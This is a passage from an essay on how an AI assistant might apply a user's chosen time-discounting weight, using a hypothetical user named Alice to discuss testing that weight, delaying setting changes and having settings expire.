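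Disclosure is useful only if the assistant applies the weight it states. Outsiders could check this with choices like those in Mazyaki and colleagues' task. If Alice's yearly factor is 0.95, a benefit of 100 in a year is worth 95 now, so the assistant should recommend waiting over taking 94 now, but not over taking 96. Testers could repeat the question with different wording and sums. If telling the model that it is a finance minister changes the answer, the setting doesn't fully control the assistant's advice.

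Even with a well-tested setting, Alice has to choose it at a particular moment, and her choice can depend on when the change takes effect. Suppose she opens the settings this evening to decide whether the assistant should keep refusing fast food. If a change takes effect at once, allowing the food is worth +1 to her, as in the first example, so she switches the refusals off. If it takes effect tomorrow, her weight of 0.4 on later periods applies to the 5 units of pleasure as well as the 10 of harm. Allowing the food is then worth 0.4 × (5 − 10) = −2, so she leaves the refusals on.

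Alice has the same preferences whether her changes take effect instantly or after a day. A designer favors her present requests by making changes instant, or her plans by adding a day's delay. Letting Alice choose the delay only raises the same problem when she chooses it.

Asking more than once helps here too. If she gives the same answer during set-up, on an ordinary morning a few weeks later and when she is about to override the setting, there is no need to choose which answer to follow. If she sees that she is patient every morning and impatient every evening, she may choose a delay before an override takes effect, or she may decide that her evening answers should count because that is when she knows what she enjoys.

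Settings should also expire. The 2025 Model Spec requires the scope a user agrees for a task to include a time limit, after which the assistant stops until she confirms a new scope. A time weight needs something similar, because one that suited Alice at thirty may not suit her after a serious illness or the birth of a child. The assistant might ask again about her diet every few months, while an annual review would probably be enough for her pension, along with a prompt whenever she reports a major change in her life.
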